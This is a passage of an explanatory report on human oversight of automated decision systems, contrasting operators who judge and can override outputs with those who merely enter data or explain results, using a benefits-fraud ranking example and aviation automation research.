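# When human operators become translators for an optimizer rather than its overseers

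## What a supervisor of an automated system is supposed to do

Organisations that let a computer program make or suggest decisions usually assign a person to notice when it gets something wrong and stop it. Pilots watch an autopilot, and welfare caseworkers review the claims that a program has marked as suspicious. These jobs also involve putting each case into a form that the program accepts and explaining the results to the people they affect. When that other work grows to fill the day, the person has in effect become a translator for the machine, often while keeping the title and responsibility of an overseer.

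To judge what is lost in such a change, we need to know what the overseer's job was before it. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, has had an answer for about forty years. Researchers still build on an early account, Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), which reports on a two-day workshop where nine specialists discussed systems that computers control and people supervise. They had power stations, aircraft and undersea vehicles in mind, but their account also applies fairly well to an office.

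### A program that ranks benefit claims

A benefits office, for example, might receive more claims than its staff can investigate. It buys a program that scores every new claim for how likely it is to be fraudulent and ranks them from highest score to lowest. Staff investigate from the top of the list until the day ends, and the office pays the rest.

A program of this sort is an *optimizer*, a system that uses its inputs to choose the output that scores best on some objective. Here the output is the ordered list. The *objective* is the quantity the ordering should maximize, such as the amount of fraud staff find per hour of investigation. The *inputs* are the data the program receives, such as income, rent, address and household size, each in its own field. If nobody entered that a claimant's mother died last month, the death doesn't affect the ranking.

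The *operator* is the person who works with the system from day to day, whatever their formal title. In this office, the operator is a caseworker. She collects payslips, decides which box an irregular income belongs in, and types it all in. This is *input work*, which means collecting, coding, formatting and phrasing what the system needs to run. She may also look at the list, see a claim near the top that she knows is honest, and pay it anyway. This is an *override*, a human decision that replaces or blocks the system's output. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button as the doors close automatically.

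Engineers write the objective as an "objective function", a formula that relates the quality of performance to errors and to the time, energy or money consumed. Sheridan and Hennessy doubted that anyone could write a complete one for a real process. They remarked that there are usually as many objective functions as there are people, and that nobody can state one except in loose, everyday words. The benefits office has the same problem. Its director wants to find fraud, the claimant wants to pay the rent on Friday, and the caseworker probably wants both. The program maximises fraud found per hour. That number leaves out other things the office cares about, which is one reason to keep a person beside the program.

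Britain uses a real program similar to this one. People who have just claimed Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million of these in 2024/25. According to the public record of DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the program uses claim data to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. DWP calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard". The employee does not see the risk rating, and the same queue contains requests from a randomly drawn control group, so the employee can infer little about a request's rating from its presence in the queue.

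Most people would call that employee a "human in the loop", a loose phrase. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to any AI system in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. That definition covers both the clerk who types in the claims and the colleague who throws out a bad result, without distinguishing between their roles.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two human roles by their causal effect on a process. A person is *in* the loop if the process cannot produce its output without their contribution, which the paper compares to a gate. A person is *on* the loop if the process produces its output by default but they can prevent or change it, which the paper compares to a switch. For example, someone who must approve a computer's action before it happens is in the loop, while someone who has thirty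 seconds to veto the action is on the loop. A compulsory signature puts the signer in the loop even if they never read the page.

This stricter definition distinguishes being necessary to a process from being a check on it, a difference the everyday phrase hides. One person can be both, but if the ranking program cannot run until the caseworker has typed in the claims, she is in the loop in the fullest sense and may never have checked a single result. It also matters which cases reach a human. DWP writes that a human makes all payment decisions, yet the same record compares the payment delays of flagged requests with those of requests "approved automatically". The employee's judgement evidently protects against wrongful refusals among the cases that reach her, but it cannot stop a fraudulent request that she never sees.

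### Five steps, and which of them are checks

Sheridan and Hennessy use the term *supervisory control* for everything a person does when supervising a complex, partly automatic process through a computer. They found that all its forms follow the same five-step cycle. The steps are given below, with the benefits office as the example.

1. *Plan.* The supervisor decides what the computer should do and when to shut it down, and sets subgoals. In the office, someone decides that staff will investigate forty claims a day and that a family facing eviction gets its money first, whatever the score.
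2. *Instruct.* The supervisor programs the plan into the computer. Someone sets the rules and thresholds of the ranking, and someone enters each day's claims in the fields provided.
3. *Monitor.* The supervisor watches the automatic operation to see whether it is satisfactory, and makes small adjustments along the way. The caseworker reads the list against the files and asks whether the claims at the top look like fraud.
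4. *Intervene.* The supervisor breaks into the automatic operation to stop one task and start another, or takes over by hand. The caseworker overrides a ranking, or, on the morning when every claim from one housing estate rises to the top, stops using the list until someone has found out why.
5. *Learn.* The supervisor gathers from experience what would make the next plan better. After six months the office compares the claims it investigated with what the investigations found, and changes the rules.

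The steps feed into one another at different speeds. The supervisor watches and adjusts continually, returns to giving new instructions some time after an intervention, and uses what they have learned to change the plan only at long intervals. Sheridan's *Automation*, a later short statement, keeps the general shape of this cycle but lists six functions, making the diagnosis of problems a separate function and replacing "instructing" with "programming".

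In office work, the "instruct" step is much larger than it looks in the 1984 engineers' diagram. Those engineers could mostly leave the collection of input to sensors, which measure things like the water temperature in a power station. No sensor can detect whether two adults at one address are a couple, so a caseworker in a benefits office has to find out and enter the answer, and has to do this kind of work again for every new claim.

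Monitoring and intervening are the steps that plainly count as checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, names nearly the same pair. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines human oversight as at least one person actively monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. Learning is also a check, but a delayed one. It comes too late for the family whose payment the office has already held up, but it may prevent the same delay for the next family.

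A supervisor does the planning and instructing before there is any output to judge. Entering a claim correctly takes care, and a wrong entry can spoil the ranking, but a caseworker who gets every field right still hasn't checked whether the ranking is good.

Some researchers who study AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own, would dispute this division. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied software developers who use such agents in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and counted the limits and instructions that developers set beforehand as a form of oversight work, which they call "a priori control". Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue philosophically for a similar view in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each reply,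 she might as well write them herself, but if she reviewed only the general pattern, she would miss the one letter that gives away unpublished results. They propose that she decide in advance what the agent may do, what it must keep confidential and what it has to bring to her, then read the logs afterwards and revise the rules. She would exercise control before and after the agent acts, and could also step in when a condition she has set is met.

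The argument is good, and it means that time spent on instructions is not automatically time taken from oversight. But it depends on the head of the research group deciding the rules and later seeing their results. Under Baum and Laux's test, a choice that nobody can revisit while the system is in use belongs to its design and does not count as correction. The caseworker fills in fields that other people chose, for a ranking whose rules she cannot change, and she may never hear how the claims turned out. Instructing belongs to oversight when the same person, or at least people who talk to each other, also plan and learn; otherwise it is just input work.

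A study of programmers found something similar. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents, then asked them to diagram how they supervised. The initial "instruct" step had largely disappeared into planning, because the agent could already act on a plan written in ordinary English. But judging the finished work, which Sheridan had included in monitoring, had become a separate stage that the study calls Review. One participant said he looks there for "the gap between my intent and the result". The developers had seen Sheridan's cycle before they drew, which may have shaped their diagrams, though they were free to depart from it and did.

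### Who translates for whom

The word "supervisory" in supervisory control comes from the supervision of people. In Sheridan and Hennessy's comparison, a human supervisor gives general directives, and the staff translate them into detailed actions. The staff also collect detailed information about how the work is going and condense it into a summary for the supervisor. In an automated system, the computer takes the place of the staff, so it translates in both directions, while the person still sets the goals and makes the judgements.

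They also wanted to spare the operator as much translation as possible, to keep the system's perceived complexity low. They conjectured that a system seems more complex, and so harder to run, the more transformations the operator has to perform, such as from a rule to an action or from a signal to a symbol.

A man tells the caseworker that he drives a taxi on some weekends and sleeps at his sister's when his flat is too cold. She turns this into one figure for income and one for household size. The next week, the program puts his claim near the top of the list, and she explains why his money is late. She has translated a general situation into the details the program needs, and then translated the program's result into something a person can use. In the 1984 picture, both tasks belong to the subordinate. The supervisor would have contributed a view on which claims deserve attention, but here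 that view comes from the program.

A director or ministry still supervises in the sense of having chosen the objective and bought the software. The roles have reversed between the program and the operator who works beside it. But the operator is the only person who both meets the claimants and sees the ranked list, so if anyone notices that the ranking is wrong in a particular case, it will probably be her.

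An office can easily, without intending to, keep counting her as the check when nearly all of her time goes to the "instruct" step. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old way of dividing work by what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers who worry about an algorithm add a human to the process and expect the strengths of the two to combine. The EDPS warns that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful results. Whether it does depends on conditions such as time, information and authority, which a position on an organisation chart does not provide.

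Sheridan and Hennessy describe people in these systems as the backup for situations that the automation cannot handle, and say that the duty to avoid mistakes weighs most on a person who is the last resort. They list how supervisors could keep the skills they would need in those situations as an open research question, a worry they took from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge.

Two established terms describe related problems. *Automation bias* is the tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it. *Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. The definitions compared in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* generally require that a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than they should and misses failures as a result.

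Both terms assume that someone has the task of checking and does it badly. The caseworker may be alert and quite sceptical of the program and still let its errors through, because her working day gives her almost no occasion to check whether the list is right. Training her to be more vigilant would not change that, but giving her an hour with the files might.

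## How a translator differs from an overseer

An *overseer* is an operator who judges the system's outputs and can and does change or stop them. A *translator* is an operator who describes the world in the system's terms, or puts its outputs into other people's terms, without judging the outputs. Both words describe what someone does with a case, so a caseworker might translate all morning and oversee for an hour after lunch.

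### What effective oversight requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. A person can reduce risks reliably, they argue, if and only if four conditions hold:

1. *Causal power.* The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
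2. *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
3. *Self-control.* The person can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Someone who is badly short of sleep may fail this condition, and so may someone whose job is too dull for a normal person to stay attentive.
4. *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due weight.

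On this account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. How much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking and report the fault. But the power has to be real, which rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or an objection that nobody considers.

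Translators differ in which condition they lack. Most have self-control, and their intentions usually fit the job they were given, which may be to enter claims accurately. An input translator typically lacks epistemic access. The caseworker may know the claimant better than anyone else in the office, but she either never sees how his claim scored or sees the score and has no *independent standard*, meaning a way to tell whether an output is right without relying on the system itself. An output translator more often lacks causal power. She can see that the claim is near the top of the list and, with the file in front of her, thinks the ranking is wrong, but she can only explain the delay.

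Overseers who have the evidence to check an AI system may still lack the time to use it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked experts in computer science and psychology to check an AI system's grading of student tests. The experts had a sample solution as an independent standard, but only 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues conclude that oversight also depends on how an employer designs the work, because people need to stay motivated as well as informed.

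Losing power may also affect how much people think they know. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a human oversight experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These are reports of feelings, but they suggest that when an organisation removes someone's choices, it also changes their sense of the situation.

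### Where the operator's judgement enters

A diagram devised for this report shows the difference between the roles. *J* is the operator's judgement of what should happen in a case, *X* is the set of inputs someone enters, *M* is the machine's output and *D* is the final decision. An arrow means that a change in one can change the next.

- Overseer: X → M → D, and also J → D once M is known
- Input translator: J → X → M → D
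- Output translator: X → M → D, with no arrow from J to D

Suppose the caseworker thinks the man who drives a taxi at weekends should be paid on Friday. As an overseer, she sees his claim near the top of the list, reads his file and pays him. As an input translator, she can act on her opinion only when she fills in the form, before anyone knows how he will score. As an output translator, she rings to tell him the money is late, but she can't change that.

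The timing matters because many mistakes are visible only after the program produces an output. A person filling in the form can't know that the program will put every claim from one housing estate at the top.

The diagram is too simple for an output translator who briefs the person making the decision. An analyst who tells a manager what a model's score means stands between M and D, and her choice of words can affect what the manager does. If she tells him that the score looks wrong and why, and he takes this into account, she has begun to oversee. If she only puts the score into plain English, she is still translating, because he gets the output without her opinion of it.

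### Counting the machine's questions

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies these arrangements more mathematically, using the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle), and continue with the answer. In the paper's version, the oracle is a person, who may be mistaken or inconsistent.

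Some of the machine's questions make no difference, so they define a *real query*. The computation must be able to branch at that point, and the branches must not all have the same set of possible outputs. The option of stopping the machine doesn't count as one of these outputs. They then distinguish three arrangements:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
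- In *endpoint action*, it asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction*, it asks more than one, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and computes between them.

A route planner can work in three ways. It can present one route for the driver to accept or ignore, or several for him to choose from. Or the driver can start with "I want to visit my sibling" and answer questions about when he is going and what he has to bring, until the program suggests a route, or perhaps taking a train instead.

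Endpoint action corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction, in which a machine queries an oracle once and returns the answer unchanged. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine may query the oracle repeatedly and work on the answers. With the same oracle, Turing reductions can solve more problems. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that, for a given person, involved interaction has the most potential for safe and reliable results.

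A translator's place in this scheme depends on how the software collects its inputs. Chiodo and colleagues don't count a driver typing a starting point and a destination into the simplest route planner as input to the computation. A caseworker who completes a form and presses "submit" is in the same position. She is a trivial monitor if she can stop the result; otherwise, the system has no human in the loop.

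Now suppose that the software interviews her instead. It asks whether the claimant has a partner, then whether the partner works, and each reply affects both the next question and the score. These are real queries, and if their number has no fixed limit, she has moved to involved interaction, the category with the most human influence. But she has supplied the same facts as before and still hasn't seen the list. (A fixed set of questions falls in between, because the machine could combine them into one large question at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions would then become a menu of more than a million options, so the difference matters to a person even where it hardly matters to a mathematician.)

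The classification therefore measures how far the output depends on a person, not whether that person judges it. Chiodo and colleagues expect the two to go together because each question exposes a little of what the machine is doing and gives the person another chance to notice a problem. This is plausible when the machine asks something revealing, such as whether an applicant's religion should be relevant, but "How many people live at this address?" reveals very little. They acknowledge that many interactions can hide superficial engagement, and they say that the human they have in mind is not the machine's "subordinate labourer", which excludes many translators.

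### Nine reasons to have a person there

Crootof and colleagues classify people in the loop by purpose. They list nine reasons a policymaker might want a person involved, and several can apply to the same person. The last column below applies the definition of a translator to their list.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Can a translator do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for unusual cases, counter bias | No |
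| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Yes, if she understands the output |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the people affected | In part, by listening and explaining |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility for the result | Only as someone to blame |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | Yes |
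| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes |
| Warm body | Keep a job for a human | Yes |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | Yes, this is her main work |

The interface role closely matches the translator. Crootof and colleagues' examples include a tax adviser who enters a client's information into a specialised program and then translates its jargon and conclusions, and a doctor who turns a patient's vague complaint into medical terms for an algorithm. They treat the role as an edge case because these people may only appear to be in the loop. They draw on *Strange Loops*, in which Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser ask whether it matters if humans only appear to be involved in a decision. One example is the clerk at a motor vehicle office who answers every complaint with "that's all the computer will let me do".

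A person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, but a person who is there to justify it only needs to understand how the machine reached it. A translator who understands the program can therefore help claimants without overseeing anything, since people find it hard to contest a decision that nobody has explained to them. Her inability to change the result becomes a problem when an office has appointed her to catch errors.

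Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud shows how much can depend on the corrective role. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93 percent of the system's fraud determinations were wrong when no person was involved, and 44 percent were wrong when a person had reviewed them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap, and 44 percent is still terrible. But a clerk who only typed in the claims and posted the letters could not have reduced either error rate.

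### Rubber stamps, lost skills, blame and pace

Several familiar complaints about working with machines resemble this one, and any of them can apply to a translator. But they concern different problems and have different remedies.

A *rubber stamp* approves outputs without considering them. In a 2023 case before the EU's Court of Justice, the company SCHUFA calculated credit scores that banks used to decide on loans. The banks received the scores and were formally free to ignore them, but as Chiodo and colleagues recount, they relied on them so heavily that the court treated the score itself as an automated decision. An input translator may never receive an output to approve, in which case urging her to use a power of refusal would achieve nothing.

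A *deskilled* worker has lost the ability to do the task that the machine took over. She would miss the bad ranking even if she had an hour with the files, so she needs retraining. A translator might find it within ten minutes, but she doesn't have time to look. Years of translating could well leave her deskilled too, but either can happen without the other.

Elish (2019) introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and so protects the technology as the front of a car protects the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor core, so they inferred from the level in a separate tank that there was too much water, and shut off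 emergency pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed "human error". These operators weren't translators, because they judged what the system was doing and overrode it, with plenty of causal power but very bad information.

The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was an overseer rather than a translator, because her job was to watch the system and intervene. She had been looking away from the road, but the car also gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before impact, according to Chiodo and colleagues. They note that criminal and civil liability fell on her.

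A translator becomes a crumple zone if the office blames a wrong refusal on her "data entry error" when the program was at fault. Long exchanges with a machine may make this more likely. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more often work passes back and forth, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused the result. But a translator can also work for decades without anyone blaming her for anything.

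The writer Cory Doctorow's term *reverse centaur* is about power at work. He calls a person assisted by a machine a centaur. In *Reverse centaurs and the failure of AI* (2021), a post on his blog Pluralistic, he defines the reverse as "a system where the machine uses the human for support". His examples include warehouse workers who pick about 100 items an hour when they walk around and more than 300 when robots set the pace. These workers have lost control of their working day, but they don't translate anything.

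In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow gives the example of a freelance writer whose name appeared on a summer reading list full of books that didn't exist. The writer had produced almost all of a 64-page supplement, and Doctorow argues that his real job was to be the "human in the loop" for an AI, on a schedule that ruled out doing it well. Progressive Geographies' *Cory Doctorow, The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (2026), a notice of the book that followed, mentions a programmer who also lacks the time to review properly, because the amount of AI-produced code is impossible to keep up with. Some translators, however, are centaurs, such as an accountant who picks her own tax software and types in her clients' figures at a pace and for a purpose that she chose.

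### Hard cases

A clerk who has read and approved every output for a year is an overseer if she would have refused a bad one. The definition requires that she "does" change outputs, but this must mean when they need changing, or no conscientious reviewer of a perfect program would count as an overseer. Sterz and colleagues understand self-control as what philosophers call guidance control, meaning roughly that a person's action comes from a process that responds to reasons, as the clerk's approvals do. In the diagram, her arrow from J to D exists even though D has never differed from M. A colleague who approved everything unread would leave the same record, and only a bad output, real or planted, would distinguish the two.

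A director may write the program's instructions and choose its objective without ever seeing a claim. She isn't a translator, because she decides what the system should aim for instead of fitting cases to terms that someone else chose. Chiodo and colleagues use the existing term "human-in-command" for people who determine a system's high-level functioning. But she can't stop a bad decision about the taxi driver, so she doesn't oversee his claim either. Like the head of the research group with her agent, she oversees the program as a whole only if she then studies its results and revises her instructions.

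Another reviewer has the right to object to any output but receives only a name and a score, so he has causal power without epistemic access. If he objected to one claim in ten at random, he would change many decisions but improve them only by luck. He isn't an overseer, because he lacks the information to judge the outputs, and he isn't translating anything either. He probably best fits the role Crootof and colleagues call a "stand-in".

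The terms "translator" and "overseer" don't cover everyone who works with a machine, and a person who isn't a translator may still be failing to oversee it. To oversee the machine, the reviewer needs the file, the director needs the results, and the caseworker who enters claims needs to see the list and have permission to change it.

### Does whoever writes the inputs have control?

A serious objection to this distinction is that the translator may have been in control all along. If the program is a fixed function *f*, then M = f(X), so whoever chooses X has in effect chosen M. Faas and colleagues even count changing a system's inputs as one way for an overseer to intervene.

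This is right for the driver with the route planner. His typing may contribute nothing to the computation in Chiodo and colleagues' sense, but it sets the destination, which matters more than any later choice between two motorways. He is entering a goal, whereas a caseworker who enters "3" for household size is reporting a fact, and if three people live in the flat, she has no choice about what to enter. The form has no box for her view on whether the family should have its money on Friday.

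Many facts can be recorded honestly in more than one way. The caseworker could enter the taxi driver's weekend earnings as last month's figure or as an average over the year. If the two figures lead to different rankings, she has some control over the result, provided the rules let her choose, she knows roughly how the program treats each figure, and the decision follows the program's output. If she doesn't know how the program treats them, her choice still affects the ranking, but she can't steer it. Some caseworkers do learn how the program works and use that knowledge to steer results.

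Even a caseworker with this kind of control can miss errors that an overseer would catch. Suppose a programming mistake makes the system read monthly rents as weekly ones. She enters the right rent but the ranking is wrong, and checking the form will not reveal the error. Someone has to compare the output with the file. If she notices that the ranking is absurd and changes the rent she entered until the ranking comes out right, she is exercising oversight, because she is using her judgement to correct an output she has seen. But correcting it through the inputs leaves no record of an override, and the programming mistake remains for the next claimant.

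## Why input work crowds out checking

Years after the caseworker stopped reviewing the ranking, her job description may still say that she does. This is *role drift*, a gradual change in what a person does in a job whose official description stays the same. When she doesn't have time for both typing and reviewing, she usually does the typing, for reasons that have little to do with which matters more.

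### What happens when she skips a task

On a busy afternoon, the operator skips checking rather than input work, because a missed input is soon noticed. If she doesn't enter a claim, the program can't rank it, the claimant gets no money, and before long he rings to ask why. But an unchecked list looks the same as a checked one, and her colleagues start work from the top of it either way.

The software reinforces this difference. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe a machine as a *finite automaton*, a standard model from computer science. It has a set of inputs that it recognises (We), a set of internal states (S), a set of outputs (O), and two rules:

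- λ: S × We → S, which gives the next state from the present state and the input
- δ: S × We → O, which gives the output from the same two things

If an operator enters something outside We, neither rule applies, and the machine does nothing or moves to a default state. If she enters a false value that the machine recognises, both rules apply as usual. A blank rent field therefore holds up the claim until she fills it, while a monthly rent in a field meant for weekly rent is accepted. The model doesn't represent whether the output is right for the claimant, so a wrong ranking doesn't stop the process either.

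Hollnagel and Dekker go further, arguing that because the machine accepts only certain responses, its design forces the user "to function as a finite state automaton". That is too strong for a caseworker who can still put the form aside and open the file, but it describes her hours on the form quite well.

They also cite a study of heart operations that shows how easily people stop noticing input work. Before each operation, technicians plugged in cables, labelled channels, zeroed the sensors and opened a particular window, because otherwise the anaesthetic team could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on its new monitors. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. A manager who thinks of that screen as normal will probably not count the time spent setting it up.

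Operators also have reason to put typing first because entry errors are easier to blame on them. An entry error is logged with a user name and a time, whereas a bad ranking could come from the data, the formula or an unusual case, and it goes unnoticed if nobody checks it. *Ironies of Automation*, a review of accidents by the retired US investigator Strauch, describes a cruise ship whose captain and staff captain entered the wrong sea state into the navigation system, then raised its steering limit to silence the alarms. The ship's turns grew, the second mate took manual control and made them worse, and the ship leaned 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. The investigators' findings included the two captains' "inappropriate inputs".

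Investigators blame people for missed checks too. When a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine and fell into a spiralling dive, they cited the captain's "failure to monitor properly the airplane's flight instruments". A dive is hard to overlook, but a missed check in a benefits office rarely comes to light this way, so a caseworker who wants to stay out of trouble has good reason to concentrate on the form.

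Now suppose the office requires a written reason for every override and none for following the list. The rule is sensible because it discourages arbitrary overrides and leaves a record that a claimant can use. But it also makes her spend several minutes, and perhaps argue with her manager, whenever she overrides the program. When she is unsure about a claim, she will therefore tend to leave it where the program put it.

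### A day of 480 minutes

Some invented figures illustrate how quickly these pressures add up. The caseworker has sixty cases and a 480-minute day, or eight minutes per case. The form takes five minutes at first, then seven after the office adds some questions, each for a decent reason. A real check, in which she compares the output with the file, takes three minutes, and 3% of outputs are wrong.

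| | Five-minute form | Seven-minute form |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on input | 300 minutes | 420 minutes |
| Time left for checking | 180 minutes (3 per case) | 60 minutes (1 per case) |
| Cases she can really check | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs per day | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wrong outputs among the checked cases, on average | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The form grew by 40%, and the number of checks fell by two thirds. In general, if a form takes *i* minutes and she has *N* cases, she can check (480 − *Ni*) / 3 of them, up to a maximum of *N*. With sixty cases that is 160 − 20*i*, so each extra minute on the five-minute form removes twenty checks, and an eight-minute form leaves no time for any.

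The figure of 0.6 is based on her picking the twenty cases at random. An experienced caseworker would pick the twenty that look strangest and probably do better. Or she might spend a minute on each of the sixty, which would let her report sixty checks but wouldn't give her time to open the files.

More cases have the same effect as a longer form. With the five-minute form and 72 cases, input takes 360 minutes, and she can check only 40. Organisations often buy automation to handle more work with the same staff, or the same work with fewer. According to Captain Dirk De Winter's *Workload management in a 2-man flight deck*, the first passenger jets had a crew of three to five. Modern ones carry many more passengers with a crew of two. Decision-making software in the US Army's Patriot air-defence missiles let operators deal with more threats at once. The time a machine saves doesn't go to supervising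 it unless someone sets that time aside.

The written reason takes less time away from checking. At ten minutes each, overriding all 1.8 wrong outputs would take eighteen minutes, the time for six checks, while the longer form took up forty. If the rule leads to fewer overrides, that is probably mainly because it makes her reluctant.

As the program improves, checking looks more like a waste of time to both her and her manager. With 3% of outputs wrong, she has to check about 33 cases to find one error, which takes 100 minutes. If only 1% are wrong, finding one takes 300 minutes. Checking may still be worth it if the error would have made a family lose their home, but that depends on how bad the errors are, which the number of checks that found nothing doesn't show.

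### Bainbridge's impossible task

Much of this argument already appears in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants under automatic control. Bainbridge observed that designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they can't think how to automate. He ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and the designers may have given little thought to how he will manage them.

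The operator's remaining tasks usually include monitoring the automatic system. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers traditionally responded by making the operator write readings in a log. Bainbridge remarks that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The log is a small example of input work that an organisation introduced to support checking, but that operators can complete without checking anything.

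Bainbridge's next objection applies even to an operator who never gets bored. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator therefore can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why his judgement should settle the matter. Bainbridge calls checking the computer in this way "an impossible task". To make it possible, the computer would have to use methods and work at a speed that the operator could follow, even where this was technically less efficient.

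This argument is strongest where the computer has all the relevant information. A caseworker can't recompute a fraud score, but she may know that the claimant's mother died last month, and the file gives her something independent to check the score against. She can check it in cases where she knows something the program doesn't, provided she has the three minutes to do so.

Bainbridge also considers a computer that tells the operator what to do. An operator who only carries out its instructions is acting as a "transducer", a device that converts a signal from one form into another, and the computer could just as well use a more reliable one. This is close to a definition of a translator. It also gives organisations a practical test, because a person they could replace with a cable without losing anything wasn't overseeing.

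But her paper doesn't fully explain the caseworker's situation. In the plants she described, sensors supplied the data, so the operator had too little to do, while the caseworker has too much. One result she cites seems to contradict the idea that a heavy workload makes people defer to the machine. In a study by Sinaiko, people left most of the task assignment to the computer when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Perhaps they trusted themselves more than the computer when it mattered. So being busy doesn't by itself turn an overseer into a translator, and much may depend on whether the extra work is judging cases or preparing input for the computer.

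Checking does sometimes waste effort. Bainbridge reports another study, by Ephrath, in which a system performed worse when operators had a computer to help them, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### Pilots as programmers

The best evidence on the effects of growing input work comes from airliners, because researchers have studied them closely since the 1980s. A *flight management system* (FMS) is a computer that holds the planned route, altitudes and speeds. Pilots enter these through a keypad and small screen, and the autopilot can then follow them from shortly after take-off almost to the runway. The FMS is also an optimizer. It calculates speeds using the cost index, an entry that sets how it weighs time against fuel.

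Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, followed crews of the new Boeing 757 at two US airlines for three years. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how it affected workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. A later summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reports that physical work decreased while planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring became more demanding. Workload could go up or down, and pilots spent less time looking out of the window near airports.

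About a decade later, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed pilots of the 757 and the similar 767 at another airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, and the answers closely resembled those Wiener had collected. Pilots also felt more comfortable with the automation as they gained experience with it.

Pilots can be comfortable using a flight management system (FMS) without always knowing what it is doing. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, gathered pilots' experiences with the FMS and tested their understanding of it in an experiment. Pilots became proficient at standard operations through training and ordinary flying, but even those with considerable experience had gaps in their knowledge of how the system worked and had trouble tracking its status and behaviour in some situations. The report attributes part of the difficulty to opaque interfaces.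 An airline may take years to discover that a pilot can't tell what the system will do next, although it quickly notices if he can't program a route.

The system's *mode* determines what it does, such as following the programmed route or holding a fixed heading. When the mode changes, the main flight display shows the new one in a temporary green box. Pilots miss 30 to 40% of these changes, according to Boeing research quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). Some of the misses happen while they are typing. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010) describes pilots who enter a new route and don't notice that the interruption has made the automation go back to holding a heading. The aircraft then flies straight on, possibly off the track they just programmed.

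#### Ten crews in a simulator

An experiment at NASA came closer to measuring the burden of input. Lee, Sanford and Slattery (1997), in *The Human Factors of FMS Usage in the Terminal Area*, put ten two-person airline crews in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and had them approach Dallas/Fort Worth airport. They flew by hand, with the autopilot, or with the autopilot following the FMS. In some of the FMS runs, air traffic control changed the route on the way.

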